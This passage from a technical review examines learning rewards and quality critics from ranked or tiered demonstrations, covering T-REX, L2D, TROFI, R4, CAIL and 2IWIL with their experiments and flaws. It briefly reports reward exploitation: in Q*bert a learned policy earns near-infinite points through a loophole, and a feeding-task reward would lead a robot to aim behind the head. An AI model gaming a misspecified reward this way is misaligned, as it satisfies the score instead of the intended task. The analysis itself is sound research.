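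Q*bert shows the opposite problem, where T-REX scored very high with a reward function that extrapolated poorly. The player hops around a pyramid, chased by an enemy called Coily. The policy found a repeatable way to earn points by making Coily jump off the edge, which never happens in the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum, whose D-REX policy did the same, call it a known loophole that allows nearly infinite points. Since an agent rewarded only for surviving also scored 17,074, T-REX's score of 32,346 is weak evidence that it learned what good play looks like.

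In Hero, the player finds a way through a maze, blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. Brown and colleagues blame T-REX's poor performance on poor extrapolation and the game's complexity, and point out that Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman also combine mazes with several objectives. Crowley and colleagues add that different parts of a long task are hard to compare. If one segment shows the player blasting through a wall and another shows a rescue, neither is clearly better play, but T-REX still labels one as better because it came from a higher-ranked run. More feedback can help. An earlier method by Ibarz and others scored 35,000 on Hero, but it used 3,400 comparisons made during training and demonstrations that scored up to 99,320.

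### When is beating the demonstrator guaranteed?

The T-REX paper contains no theory of when extrapolation succeeds. Brown, Goo and Niekum supply a sufficient condition as Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper. Let R* be the true reward and R̂(s) = w·φ(s) the learned one, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let ε(s) be the error R*(s) − R̂(s), and let π̂ be the policy that the learner ends up with. Then π̂ has a higher true return than the demonstrations do on average if

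J(π* | R*) − J(D | R*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

The left side is the gap between the return of the best possible policy π* and the average return of the demonstrations D. On the right, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference, over all features, between the discounted totals that π* and π̂ are expected to accumulate.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01. Over a whole run, these errors add up to at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. They could make π̂ look better than it is by 1 and π* look worse than it is by 1, so the error term is 2. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, and it is enough for the demonstrator's return to be more than 2 + ε_Φ below that of π*. The error term rises to 20 with errors of up to 0.1, and to 100 with errors of up to 0.5, when no demonstrator is bad enough to satisfy the condition.

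The ε_Φ term sometimes makes the condition stricter than necessary, because two equally good policies can accumulate very different features. If reinforcement learning finds a policy that is optimal under R̂, the term is unnecessary. Such a policy scores at least as well as π* under the learned reward, and the errors can change that comparison by at most 2, so a gap of more than 2 is sufficient.

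The condition becomes easier to meet as the demonstrator gets worse, so poor demonstrations can still be useful in principle. The theorem is hard to use in practice because the error bound has to hold in every state, including states that no demonstration contains, and a good fit to the comparisons doesn't guarantee this. Checking the condition also requires knowing R*. The theorem applies equally to a reward obtained without rankings.

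Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a guarantee of better performance is also weaker than a guarantee of the right reward. They construct a case where the T-REX loss selects a wrong reward even though every comparison is correct. There are three actions, and only action a has any true value. One demonstrator always takes a, two others almost always take b and otherwise take a, and a fourth always takes c. The comparisons rank each of the first three above the fourth. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. If the two mixed demonstrators take a 1% of the time, giving all the reward to a produces a loss of 1.69, and giving it all to b produces a loss of 1.33. The loss favours b because two comparisons support it and only one strongly supports a.

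The example depends on the data having no comparisons between the demonstrator who takes a and the two who prefer b. A full ranking would include those two comparisons, and the reward that favours a would then have the lowest loss. T-REX normally uses every pair in its ranking, so it avoids this problem. The problem is more likely with crowd answers when the unsure pairs are removed, because removing them can leave similar gaps.

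### Scoring runs without optimising the score

Once trained, a T-REX network can score any run of the same task, even if no one has ranked the run or knows which actions produced it. The network takes the states one at a time. When Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true returns in the Atari games, they were also testing this ability, although their only aim was to check whether the reward was suitable for reinforcement learning.

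The undetermined constant can change how runs of different lengths rank. If every state's score rises by 1, a Square recording of 357 steps gains 172 more than one of 185 steps, which could reverse their order. Dividing each run's total score by its length removes this effect, but it also removes any direct penalty for being slow.

Scoring recorded runs asks much less of the network than serving as a reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the difference on three simulated robot tasks, with 52,326 comparisons for each. Their learned rewards ordered 93% to 98% of new pairs correctly. The policies trained on them did far worse than policies trained on the true reward:

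| Task | New pairs ordered correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all recorded runs bring the spoon towards the mouth from the front. A reward that keeps rising as the spoon moves towards the back of the head orders those runs well, but its maximum is behind the head. A policy trained on this reward with reinforcement learning would learn to move the spoon there. The error would do little harm if the reward were only used to filter new recordings, as long as the spoon also approaches from the front in those.

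Later methods are designed to make the optimisation safer. T-REX learns a single reward function, while Bayesian REX draws many that fit the ranking (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*). Freezing all but the last layer of the network lets it draw 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a laptop. A policy that does well under some of them and badly under others may be exploiting an error. The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) learns its scores without a ranking and keeps revising them on the agent's own behaviour while the policy trains.

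Recent papers still use T-REX. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses it to learn rewards from the trajectories of business software agents, and *TROFI* (2025) trains it on a ranked subset and then scores every state in the full dataset. Both use the scores for reinforcement learning rather than to decide which demonstrations to keep.

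## How does a critic trained on labelled demonstrations score unlabelled ones?

T-REX was designed to learn a reward function, but its network can also score recordings that nobody has ranked. Learning to Discern (L2D; Kuhar and colleagues, Conference on Robot Learning, 2023) uses the same kind of ranking loss to filter recordings. It learns from recordings sorted into tiers, scores short segments of new recordings, and combines the segment scores to decide which recordings to keep. A cloning algorithm then trains a policy on those recordings.

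### Turning segments into embeddings

L2D first adds a time stamp, t/T, to every state, where t is the current step and T is the number of steps in the recording. The stamp rises from 0 at the start to nearly 1 at the end. Kuhar and colleagues added it because the same state can deserve different scores at different points in a task. In the Square task, for example, an open gripper above the nut is normal at the beginning of an attempt, but near the end it probably means that the operator dropped the nut.

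L2D then cuts the recording into segments of 48 steps. A neural network called the encoder converts each segment into an embedding, a list of 12 numbers. The encoder uses only the states, not the operator's actions.

Training arranges the embeddings so that similar segments lie close together. Each training example is a triplet, made up of an anchor segment, a positive segment that should end up near the anchor, and a negative segment that should end up further away. If d is the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

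loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m).

The margin m sets how much further from the anchor the negative has to be than the positive. If m is 1, and the positive is 0.5 from the anchor and the negative 1.2, the loss is 0.3. Training shifts the embeddings until the negative is at least 1 further away than the positive.

Kuhar and colleagues choose triplets in two ways. Tier triplets make the embedding reflect quality by taking the anchor and the positive from two recordings in the same tier, and the negative from a recording in another tier. Position triplets rely on knowledge of the task instead of tiers. Every Square recording ends with the nut on the peg, so the end of a bad recording can look just like the end of a good one. A position triplet takes the final segments of two recordings as anchor and positive, whatever their tiers, and a segment from another part of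 a recording as the negative. Opening segments can be used the same way.

Training on tier triplets alone would push apart the endings of good and bad recordings even where the task gives no basis for separating them, and the encoder might then pick up an operator's irrelevant habits. Kuhar and colleagues similarly argue that stretches common to all recordings help prevent overfitting to particular demonstrators. But position triplets suit only some tasks. If the task is to set down a glass gently, good and bad attempts differ most at the end, and pulling the embeddings of their endings together would hide the difference.

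### From segment scores to a verdict

The critic is a second, smaller network that maps an embedding to a single score. Training repeatedly draws one segment from each of two tiers and applies the ranking loss. As in T-REX, each segment has the same label as its whole recording, so some labels are wrong.

L2D neither has nor needs an equivalent of T-REX's rule that the better segment must not start earlier than the worse one. A reward function for a game should rise as the player makes progress, but a quality score should be as high at the start of a good recording as at the end, so it makes sense to compare an early good segment with a late bad one.

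The last step combines the scores of a recording's segments into one score for the recording. L2D first scores segments from all the labelled recordings and fits a Gaussian mixture model to the scores, with one bell curve for each tier. It then assigns each segment of a new recording to the tier whose curve makes the segment's score most probable. The recording's final score is the percentage of its segments assigned to the good tier. L2D ranks the unlabelled recordings by this percentage and keeps those at the top.

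Suppose the curves for bad, okay and good are centred on −2, 0 and 2, with the same height and a standard deviation of 1. The dividing lines between the tiers are then at −1 and 1. A segment that scores 1.3 has a 64% probability of being good and a 35% probability of being okay, so it counts as good. Now take two recordings of 240 steps, with five segments each:

| Recording | Segment scores | Good segments | Mean score |
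|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3, 1.2, −3.0, 1.4, 1.1 | 4 of 5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8, 0.9, 3.0, 2.6, 0.7 | 2 of 5 | 1.6 |

L2D ranks A above B, although B has the higher mean. The −3.0 in recording A might be a dropped nut, but it lowers A's score no more than a segment score of 0.9 would. This seems reasonable when an operator recovers from a single slip, but it would be a poor rule for tasks in which one mistake ruins the whole attempt.

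The paper is not entirely consistent about this step. The main text gives the rule above for the robomimic experiments, but a figure caption describes a different procedure, in which L2D computes the mean and variance of a recording's scores and the mixture model predicts one label from them. A procedure that relied mainly on the mean would favour B.

The mixture model can also penalise unusually good work. If the good curve is narrow and the okay curve is wide, a score far above both is more probable under the okay curve. For example, with a good curve centred on 2 (standard deviation 0.5) and an okay curve centred on 0 (standard deviation 2), a segment that scores 5 counts as okay. L2D is therefore better suited to finding recordings that resemble the labelled good ones than to recognising better ones.

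Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, L2D, keeps or discards whole recordings, even though a poor recording may contain useful stretches. The segment scores could in principle help find those stretches. Kuhar and colleagues also note that L2D assumes a clear division between high and low quality, which is unclear for many tasks and personal styles.

### Results on the Square recordings

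Both main tests split the Square recordings into a labelled and an unlabelled half, each with 50 recordings per tier.

In the first test, each of the six operators contributed 25 recordings to each half. L2D selected 50 recordings, of which 43 were good, four okay and three bad, while random selection found 18 good ones. Every policy's training data also included 50 labelled good recordings, so the paper's count for L2D is 93 good recordings out of 100. Policies succeeded in 66% of trials with L2D's selection and 44% with the random one. An oracle that selected all 50 good recordings also reached 66%. ILEED, a method that estimates expertise without labels, reached 54%.

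The second test is harder because the labelled and unlabelled recordings come from different people. Each tier has two operators, so one supplies the labelled recordings and the other supplies the unlabelled ones. The policies were trained only on the 50 selected recordings, which probably explains why even the oracle's success rate is lower than in the first test.

| Selection method | Good | Okay | Bad | Policy success |
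|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Triplet loss alone | 23 | 20 | 7 | 0.36 |
| ELICIT | 23 | 20 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Ranking loss alone | 27 | 20 | 3 | 0.38 |
| L2D | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

ELICIT accepts recordings whose actions match the predictions of a policy trained on good data. The row for ranking loss alone shows Kuhar and colleagues' adaptation of T-REX. This method accepted only three bad recordings, the same number as L2D, so L2D's advantage over it comes entirely from telling good recordings from okay ones.

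The policy results are less precise than the table suggests. Kuhar and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. All ten success rates in the two tests are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each comes from 50 trials of a single policy. If so, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about 0.1 from the trials alone. L2D's lead over random selection is probably real, but chance could easily explain both its lead of 0.06 over the ranking loss alone and its deficit of 0.02 against the oracle.

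A policy can also do better on this data than the oracle does. In the first test, the oracle trains on all 100 good recordings, and Mandlekar and colleagues also got a 66% success rate from those recordings with the same recurrent cloning method. They got 78% when they used all 300 recordings, good and bad, so for this learner a perfect filter did worse than no filter. Kuhar and colleagues don't compare L2D with training on everything, so their results show how well L2D finds good recordings, but not whether discarding the others is worthwhile.

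### Which components matter

To see what each component contributes, Kuhar and colleagues added the components one at a time in the test with new operators. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the critic's scores for the three tiers were. This is the average distance one tier's scores would have to move to match the distribution of another's.

| Version of the critic | Good–okay | Good–bad | Okay–bad | Total |
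|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss alone | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0.420 |
| + tier triplets | 0.337 | 0.213 | 0.414 | 0.964 |
| + time stamps | 0.535 | 0.649 | 0.589 | 1.773 |
| + position triplets | 0.604 | 0.848 | 0.417 | 1.869 |

Kuhar and colleagues take the rising total as evidence that every component helps. But the total is an imperfect measure, because doubling all of a critic's scores doubles every distance without changing any ranking. They don't mention putting different critics' scores on a common scale.

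Comparing the three distances for the same critic avoids this problem. If the okay tier's scores lay between those of the good and bad tiers, the good–bad distance would equal the sum of the other two distances. With the ranking loss and tier triplets, it is instead the smallest of the three, so that critic separated the tiers but did not put them in the right order. Adding time stamps made the good–bad distance the largest, though still far short of the sum of the others (0.649 against 1.124). Position triplets brought it much closer (0.848 against 1.021), so they probably help more than the small rise in the total suggests.

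A further experiment, with a different encoder, tested the position triplets in more detail. Without them the total was 0.72. Adding triplets from the beginnings of recordings raised it to 0.87, and also adding copies of segments with altered timing raised it to 0.92. Triplets from the endings then raised the total to 1.24.

These experiments measure separation, not the number of good recordings selected or the success of the resulting policies. In the second test, L2D found 39 good recordings and the ranking loss alone found 27, which suggests that the added components improve selection. The test doesn't show how much each component contributes.

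### New recordings and real robots

Kuhar and colleagues also collected their own recordings from a varied group of operators. One set covered the Square task again, in simulation. The other two came from a real robot arm, which had to stack one object on another or lift an object. The Square and Stack sets each had 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled recordings, and the Lift set had 60 of each. In all three tasks, the policies were trained on the best labelled recordings together with the selected unlabelled ones.

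| Task | Good share, random | Good share, L2D | Success, random | Success, L2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (simulated) | 37% | 95% | 10% | 32% |
| Stack (real) | 33% | 97% | 50% | 80% |
| Lift (real) | 33% | 45% | 30% | 53% |

L2D's selection for Stack was almost perfect. Pictures in the paper show that the policy trained on randomly selected recordings sometimes waved the arm around the target or dropped the cube from an unsafe height. The paper also shows the critic's scores for two Stack recordings, in which jittery and waving segments score lower than the rest. This is the most direct evidence that L2D responds to flaws in the movement itself, but there are only two examples.

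The policy results for Stack are much weaker evidence than the selection results. They come from ten trials per policy, with eight successes for one and five for the other. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time.

On Lift, fewer than half of the recordings L2D selected were good, only slightly better than chance, although Mandlekar and colleagues describe the task as the simplest in robomimic. Kuhar and colleagues don't explain the result. Perhaps good and okay attempts at such a short movement look nearly the same, which would be an example of the blurred division they list as a limitation. The smaller labelled set may also have mattered. The success rate still rose from 30% to 53%, so either the few extra good recordings helped a lot or much of the increase had another cause, such as luck.

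### Recognising the operator instead of the quality

The labels in the Square data describe operators, not single recordings. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, also give each robomimic recording the quality score of the person who made it.

This creates a shortcut in the test with familiar operators. A program that could recognise each of the six people by some harmless habit, such as how high they lift the nut, could look up the person's tier in the labelled data and select 50 good recordings out of 50 without measuring quality. L2D's 43 out of 50 could therefore come from judging quality, recognising people, or both. L2D also gets no credit for spotting a careless attempt by a good operator, because that attempt counts as good. Kuhar and colleagues stress that behaviour can vary drastically between attempts by the same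 person.

Researchers who measure surgical skill have the same problem, since their datasets also contain repeated performances by a few people. In one kind of test, they hold back a single performance by each surgeon, so the program has trained on other performances by everyone it assesses. In the other, they hold back all performances by one surgeon. *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2016) reports that overall accuracy fell by 16% in the second kind of test.

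That drop doesn't prove the program had been recognising surgeons, because new surgeons are harder to assess for other reasons too. Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), who assess surgical skill from video, however, report 96.9% accuracy with surgeons left out of training on JIGSAWS, a public dataset of tasks such as suturing and knot-tying. They include results for familiar surgeons only for comparison with earlier work, and note that scores on that test are known to be near the maximum.

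L2D's test with new operators rules out the simple lookup, because the critic was not trained on recordings of the people it scored and still found 39 of the 50 good ones. But it learned from only one person per tier, so any consistent difference between these three people could separate the tiers, whether or not it is related to skill. *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks* (2019) describes a milder form of this problem in JIGSAWS, which has only two experts and two surgeons of intermediate skill, so holding back one expert leaves only one to learn from. The trained network classified most novice performances correctly but did poorly on the other two groups, and the paper concludes that the dataset is too small for a meaningful test of this kind.

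L2D's success is also weaker evidence because so few people made the recordings. A critic that scored an irrelevant habit in which the three new operators happen to differ would rank them in an arbitrary order, and the good operator would come first one time in three. Finding 39 good recordings by one person is therefore much weaker evidence than finding 39 by 39 people. There are eight ways to choose which operator in each tier supplies the labelled recordings, and Kuhar and colleagues report only one set of results. Repeating the test for all eight would show how much the results depend on that choice, and would need no new data.

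Other datasets make it harder for a critic to succeed by recognising operators. In one robomimic dataset for the Can task, where the arm moves a can from one bin to another, a single operator recorded both a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. Hejna and colleagues use crowdsourced recordings, each with its own human quality score. Kuhar and colleagues' own recordings may also be labelled individually, but it is unclear from the paper whether the labels describe recordings or operators.

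### Measuring the duration instead of the quality

A critic can also use duration as a shortcut, even with new operators. L2D seems at first to prevent this, because all segments have 48 steps and a recording's score is a percentage, so having more segments doesn't in itself raise or lower the score.

The time stamps reintroduce information about duration. The stamp rises by 1/T at each step, so over a 48-step segment it rises by 47/T. That is 0.25 for a recording of 185 steps and 0.13 for one of 357 steps, the average lengths for the better and worse operators. A single segment is therefore enough to work out the length of the whole recording. Kuhar and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their definition of the stamp. This doesn't show that the critic uses duration, only that it could.

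If the critic did use duration, it would do well on this data. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) tested how well simple measurements distinguish the better from the worse operators in the Square recordings. Duration alone had an AUROC of 0.936, which means that in a random pair with one recording from each group, the better operator's is shorter about 94% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that the shortest 75 of the 300 recordings include 60 by better operators and three by worse ones.

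80% of the recordings selected by duration alone are good, compared with 78% of those L2D selects from new operators and 86% of those it selects from familiar ones. The comparison somewhat favours duration, because that method had to select only a quarter of the recordings and L2D had to select a third. But selecting by duration required no labels or training. Kuhar and colleagues didn't include duration among their baselines, so it is unclear whether L2D would beat it on the same 150 recordings.

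The component experiments are consistent with this suspicion. Adding time stamps tripled the gap between good and bad scores, from 0.213 to 0.649, more than any other addition. But the results fit Kuhar and colleagues' explanation equally well, since the stamps also indicate the stage of the task being scored. Giving all 48 states in a segment the same stamp, such as the middle state's, could help separate the two explanations. The stamp would still indicate the stage, but the critic could no longer calculate T from it. The critic could still detect slow movement from the states, because a slow arm covers less distance in 48 steps.

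Bassi shows that duration can easily be mistaken for quality. Spectral arc length, a published measure of smooth movement, has a correlation of 0.96 with duration. Its AUROC for identifying the better operators is 0.898, but among recordings of similar length, between 200 and 240 steps, it is 0.480, about what guessing would give.

The data also contain a sign of skill besides duration. Within the same range of lengths, average jerk, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes, has an AUROC of 0.896, although it does slightly worse than guessing on the full set. Better operators apparently move more smoothly than worse operators who take a similar time. A good critic could pick this up, and testing L2D within this range would show whether L2D does, though the test would include only 30 recordings, 13 of them by worse operators.

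A critic may be right to use duration. Mandlekar and colleagues call the length of the recordings a proxy for their quality, and most people would prefer a robot that finishes sooner. But a critic that has learned to prefer short recordings would fail wherever care takes time. This happens in Robomimic's Can dataset with deliberate failures, where the failed attempts are usually shorter because the operator tosses the can away instead of placing it. Bassi found that preferring the shorter recording ranks a success above a failure only 19% of the time. The opposite pattern is probably more common. When Hejna and colleagues had operators make mistakes on purpose on a real robot, the poor recordings were much longer than the good ones, so duration can be an easy clue even in a dataset designed to vary quality.

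The time stamp depends on T, which is unknown until an attempt is over, so L2D can't score an attempt in progress. Using the critic as a reward function for reinforcement learning would therefore require a different time stamp, or at least an estimate of each attempt's length.

### How scarce were the labels?

Kuhar and colleagues present L2D as a way to learn from a small batch of labelled recordings, but in every experiment the labelled set is as large as the unlabelled one, with 150, 100 or 60 recordings in each. Someone who has already labelled half of a dataset could label the rest with the same effort. A critic becomes valuable when a few dozen labels must cover thousands of recordings, and they don't test L2D under those conditions.

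A person with 150 labelled recordings could instead train a policy on the 50 good ones and ignore the unlabelled set. The paper doesn't report this baseline for the test with familiar operators. The closest figure is the oracle's 46% in the other test, from 50 good recordings by one person. Training on L2D's selection together with the labelled good recordings gave 66%, which suggests that the selected recordings help.

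The labelled demonstrations came from only six operators in the first test and three in the second. Halving the number of recordings per person might therefore matter little, while adding a second person to each tier might help a great deal. Kuhar and colleagues did not vary the number of recordings per person or the number of people per tier.

As the paper describes it, L2D trains only on the labelled half of the recordings, and the finished critic then scores the unlabelled half. Adding more unlabelled recordings would therefore not change the critic in its published form. However, the encoder could also learn from unlabelled recordings, including those by operators missing from the labelled set, because position triplets need no quality labels.

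## What other methods spread a few labels over many demonstrations?

Unlike L2D, several other methods train on the unlabelled recordings too, because even without labels these can show which attempts resemble each other. Nearly all of these methods produce a policy rather than a list of recordings to keep, so researchers test them mainly by how well the policy performs. That is only indirect evidence of how well the method judged the recordings.

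All these methods assume that similar behaviour has similar quality. Without that assumption, a label on one demonstration couldn't be used to infer the quality of any other. The methods differ in how they define similarity and in whether they use their own predictions as new training labels.

### Scoring a whole dataset with T-REX

*TROFI* comes from researchers at the video-game company Electronic Arts. Game studios have many recordings of people playing but often no reward function that captures good play. TROFI trains a T-REX network on a ranked subset of the recordings and uses it to score every state. It then applies offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from fixed recordings without making new attempts at the task.

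The offline algorithm, TD3+BC, learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the future reward after action a in state s. It then looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

over all recorded pairs (s, a). The first term favours actions that lead to high rewards. The second is the cloning loss from the first section, which keeps the policy close to what the recordings show and so limits its chances to exploit errors in the learned reward. The factor λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so doubling every reward doesn't change the balance between the two terms. Adding a constant to every reward can change it, however, and a T-REX ranking leaves that constant undetermined.

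The main experiments use 12 standard datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots, with scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. TROFI averages 85, slightly more than the same algorithm with the true reward (83) and far more than plain cloning (49). But the 85 averages the best of four results for each dataset, from runs that ranked 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the recordings. Someone without the true reward couldn't tell which result was best. With 5% ranked throughout, the average is 80, still close to the result with the true reward. For the Hopper robot, 5% is only ten recordings, according to the paper.

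The experiments also include a constant-reward control, which the Atari tests of T-REX lacked at first. With a constant reward, the same algorithm averages 36, so the ranking clearly contributes a lot here.

TROFI does much worse on 12 datasets of a simulated robot hand, where it averages 11 and plain cloning averages 59. The ranking is probably not the cause, since using the true reward instead gives an average of only 10. Replacing TD3+BC with another offline algorithm, IQL, raises TROFI's average to 49. A policy can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its critic.

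### Learning from rating classes

Tiers such as bad, okay and good can be turned into pairs, as in L2D, but a loss can also use them directly. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose such a loss as part of a method called R4. Each training step draws one recording from every class, predicts their returns with the reward model and ranks the predictions from 0 upwards. The loss compares each recording's predicted rank R̂ with its class c, where 0 is the worst class:

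loss = average of (R̂(τ) − c(τ))² over the recordings drawn.

Suppose the model ranks a bad Square recording above an okay one, with the good one on top. The ranks are 1, 0 and 2 instead of 0, 1 and 2, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. Reversing the whole order gives a loss of (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67. Ordinary ranks jump when two scores cross and otherwise stay constant, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually as the scores approach each other.

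R4's loss differs from the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss mainly in how it treats the gaps between scores. The Bradley–Terry loss can always fall further if the gap between a better and a worse recording grows. With exact ranks, R4's loss is zero as soon as the order is right, however small the gaps are. Under R4, recordings in the same class can also have very different scores. An earlier rating method by White and others instead pulls the returns in each class towards the middle of a preset band.

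In an example by Kim and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry loss selects a wrong reward from three correct comparisons. The wrong reward leaves one comparison tied, while the right reward satisfies all three, two of them narrowly. With exact ranks, R4's loss would be zero only for the right reward. Soft ranks weaken this protection against selecting the wrong reward, because nearly equal scores have nearly equal soft ranks.

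Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with noise-free ratings and exact ranks, the rewards that minimise their loss are exactly those that place every recording above all recordings from lower tiers. Minimising the loss therefore narrows down the possible rewards as much as satisfying every comparison between tiers would, but no further. With noisy ratings, the loss fits the average rating a recording would receive, so occasional rating errors do little harm if better recordings still get higher ratings on average.

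R4 was also tested with eight people, seven of whom had a background in computing or AI. The participants read a description of good and bad behaviour, then rated short clips of a simulated robot arm, a hopping robot or both. They chose their own number of rating classes, from 4 to 12. R4 learned a reward from 100 ratings per person and task, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy on that reward in the simulator. The hopping robot's average return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the earlier rating method, which was trained on the same ratings. The study didn't compare ratings with pairwise choices by the same people.

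The R4 experiments include no unlabelled demonstrations. R4's reward model could score them the way TROFI's does, and the ratings would then spread to them because the network tends to give similar states similar rewards.

### Adjusting the weights until the ranking comes out right

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses the unranked recordings during training. Its method, CAIL, gives every recorded step a weight called its confidence. CAIL learns these weights from a ranking of a few recordings while it learns a reward and a policy.

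The underlying imitation method is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains one network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrators' steps from the policy's, and trains the policy to make its steps indistinguishable from theirs. The discriminator also supplies a reward function. Plain AIRL imitates good and bad demonstrators alike, but weighting the steps by confidence makes it imitate mostly the high-confidence ones.

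This leads to an optimisation problem with two levels. The inner level finds the network parameters θ that minimise the imitation loss L_in for given confidences β. The outer level looks for the confidences that make the resulting reward order the ranked recordings correctly. For each ranked pair, the outer loss L_out is practically

max(0, predicted return of the worse recording − predicted return of the better one),

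so a pair in the right order costs nothing. Solving the inner problem from scratch after every change in β would take far too long. CAIL instead takes one small step at a time:

1. θ′ = θ − μ ∇L_in(θ, β), a trial update of the network with the current confidences;
2. β_new = β − α ∇L_out(θ′), where the gradient measures how the trial result would change with each confidence;
3. θ_new = θ − μ ∇L_in(θ, β_new), the real update with the new confidences.

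Here μ and α are learning rates. The chain rule shows what the second step does. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the imitation loss for recorded step i, and G the gradient of the ranking loss after the trial update. Leaving aside the normalisation of the weights, the confidence in step i changes by

αμ (gᵢ · G).

In CAIL, the weight of step i rises if imitating that step changes the network in a way that also helps satisfy the ranking, and falls if the change works against the ranking. Suppose the ranked Square recordings place an attempt with hovering below one without it. Imitating a hovering step from an unranked recording raises the reward for hovering, which makes the ranking harder to satisfy, so that step loses weight. Two steps are similar in CAIL if imitating them would change the network in similar ways.

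Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss never rises from one iteration to the next if the gradients of the two losses point in sufficiently similar directions. This guarantee concerns only agreement with the ranked recordings, not how good the policy is by the ranker's standard, and a handful of recordings may leave much of that standard undetermined.

The most direct test with few labels appears in *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021). In the Reacher task, a simulated arm has to reach a target without wasting energy. The dataset has 200 recordings from five policies, one of them optimal. The table gives average returns, where values closer to zero are better:

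| Ranked recordings | 2 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX | −83.7 | −82.3 | −91.8 | −38.6 | −27.2 |
| CAIL | −8.0 | −7.3 | −7.1 | −7.5 | −7.8 |

The optimal policy scores −4.3, and plain AIRL, which uses no ranking, scores −25.9. A single comparison therefore improves CAIL a great deal, and the other 198 labels apparently add nothing.

A likely explanation is that the recordings already contain the behaviour the policy has to learn. A fifth of them are optimal, so the ranking only has to indicate which end of the range is good. With two ranked recordings, the outer loss is zero whenever the reward ranks that pair correctly, and the confidences then stop changing. One comparison may be enough for Reacher, but a task where quality has several independent aspects would probably need more. The researchers varied the number of labels only on Reacher.

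The comparison with T-REX also changes two things at once. T-REX ignores the unranked recordings when it learns a reward, and its policy can then move far from any recording. TROFI's results suggest that T-REX rewards can be useful with few rankings if the policy stays close to the data.

CAIL doesn't need optimal recordings to do well. On Ant, a four-legged walking robot, it beat every other method by a statistically significant margin after the researchers removed the optimal recordings. With those included, its lead was not significant (p = 0.14). In a test with 5% of the recordings ranked, a real robot arm had to move a bottle around an obstacle, and CAIL succeeded in all 100 trials while plain AIRL succeeded in 33. The researchers had designed the recordings for the arm by hand to range from good to bad, so the test doesn't show how well CAIL handles the varied habits of real operators.

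### Predicting confidence from labelled steps

*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu and others, 2019) uses a more detailed label, in which an annotator estimates the probability that a recorded step comes from optimal behaviour. Only some of the steps are labelled this way. The paper's method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to predict the probability for the remaining steps, then uses the predictions as weights in adversarial imitation. *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) identifies faults in both stages and proposes corrections.

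The classifier gives each step x a score g(x), where a high score means high confidence. With the logistic loss ℓ(z) = ln(1 + exp(−z)), 2IWIL minimises

average over labelled steps of [r ℓ(g) + (1 − r) ℓ(−g) − β ℓ(−g)] + average over unlabelled steps of β ℓ(−g).

The first two terms fit the labels in the usual way. Here β is the unlabelled share of the data, not a confidence as in CAIL. If the labelled and unlabelled steps come from the same distribution, the two terms with β cancel on average, and including them makes the loss estimate less noisy.

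A flexible network can exploit these terms, however. If 20% of the steps have labels, β is 0.8. For a labelled step with r = 0.5, the coefficient of ℓ(−g) is then 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.3. Because ℓ(−g) grows without limit as g grows, the network can keep lowering the loss by raising the score of this mediocre step. For an unlabelled step, the only term is β ℓ(−g), which falls as the score falls. The network therefore overrates the labelled steps and underrates the unlabelled ones.

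Liu and colleagues add matching terms in ℓ(g), so that the pressure on the scores acts in both directions. They also limit the combined value of all the extra terms to a narrow band around zero. On Ant, these changes reduced the average error in predicted confidence from 0.21 to 0.06, and the error fell on the five other tasks too. But while the combined value is outside the band, the unlabelled steps have no effect on the classifier's training, so they may have contributed little to the improvement. Liu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a classifier trained on the labelled steps alone, which would show how much the unlabelled steps contributed.

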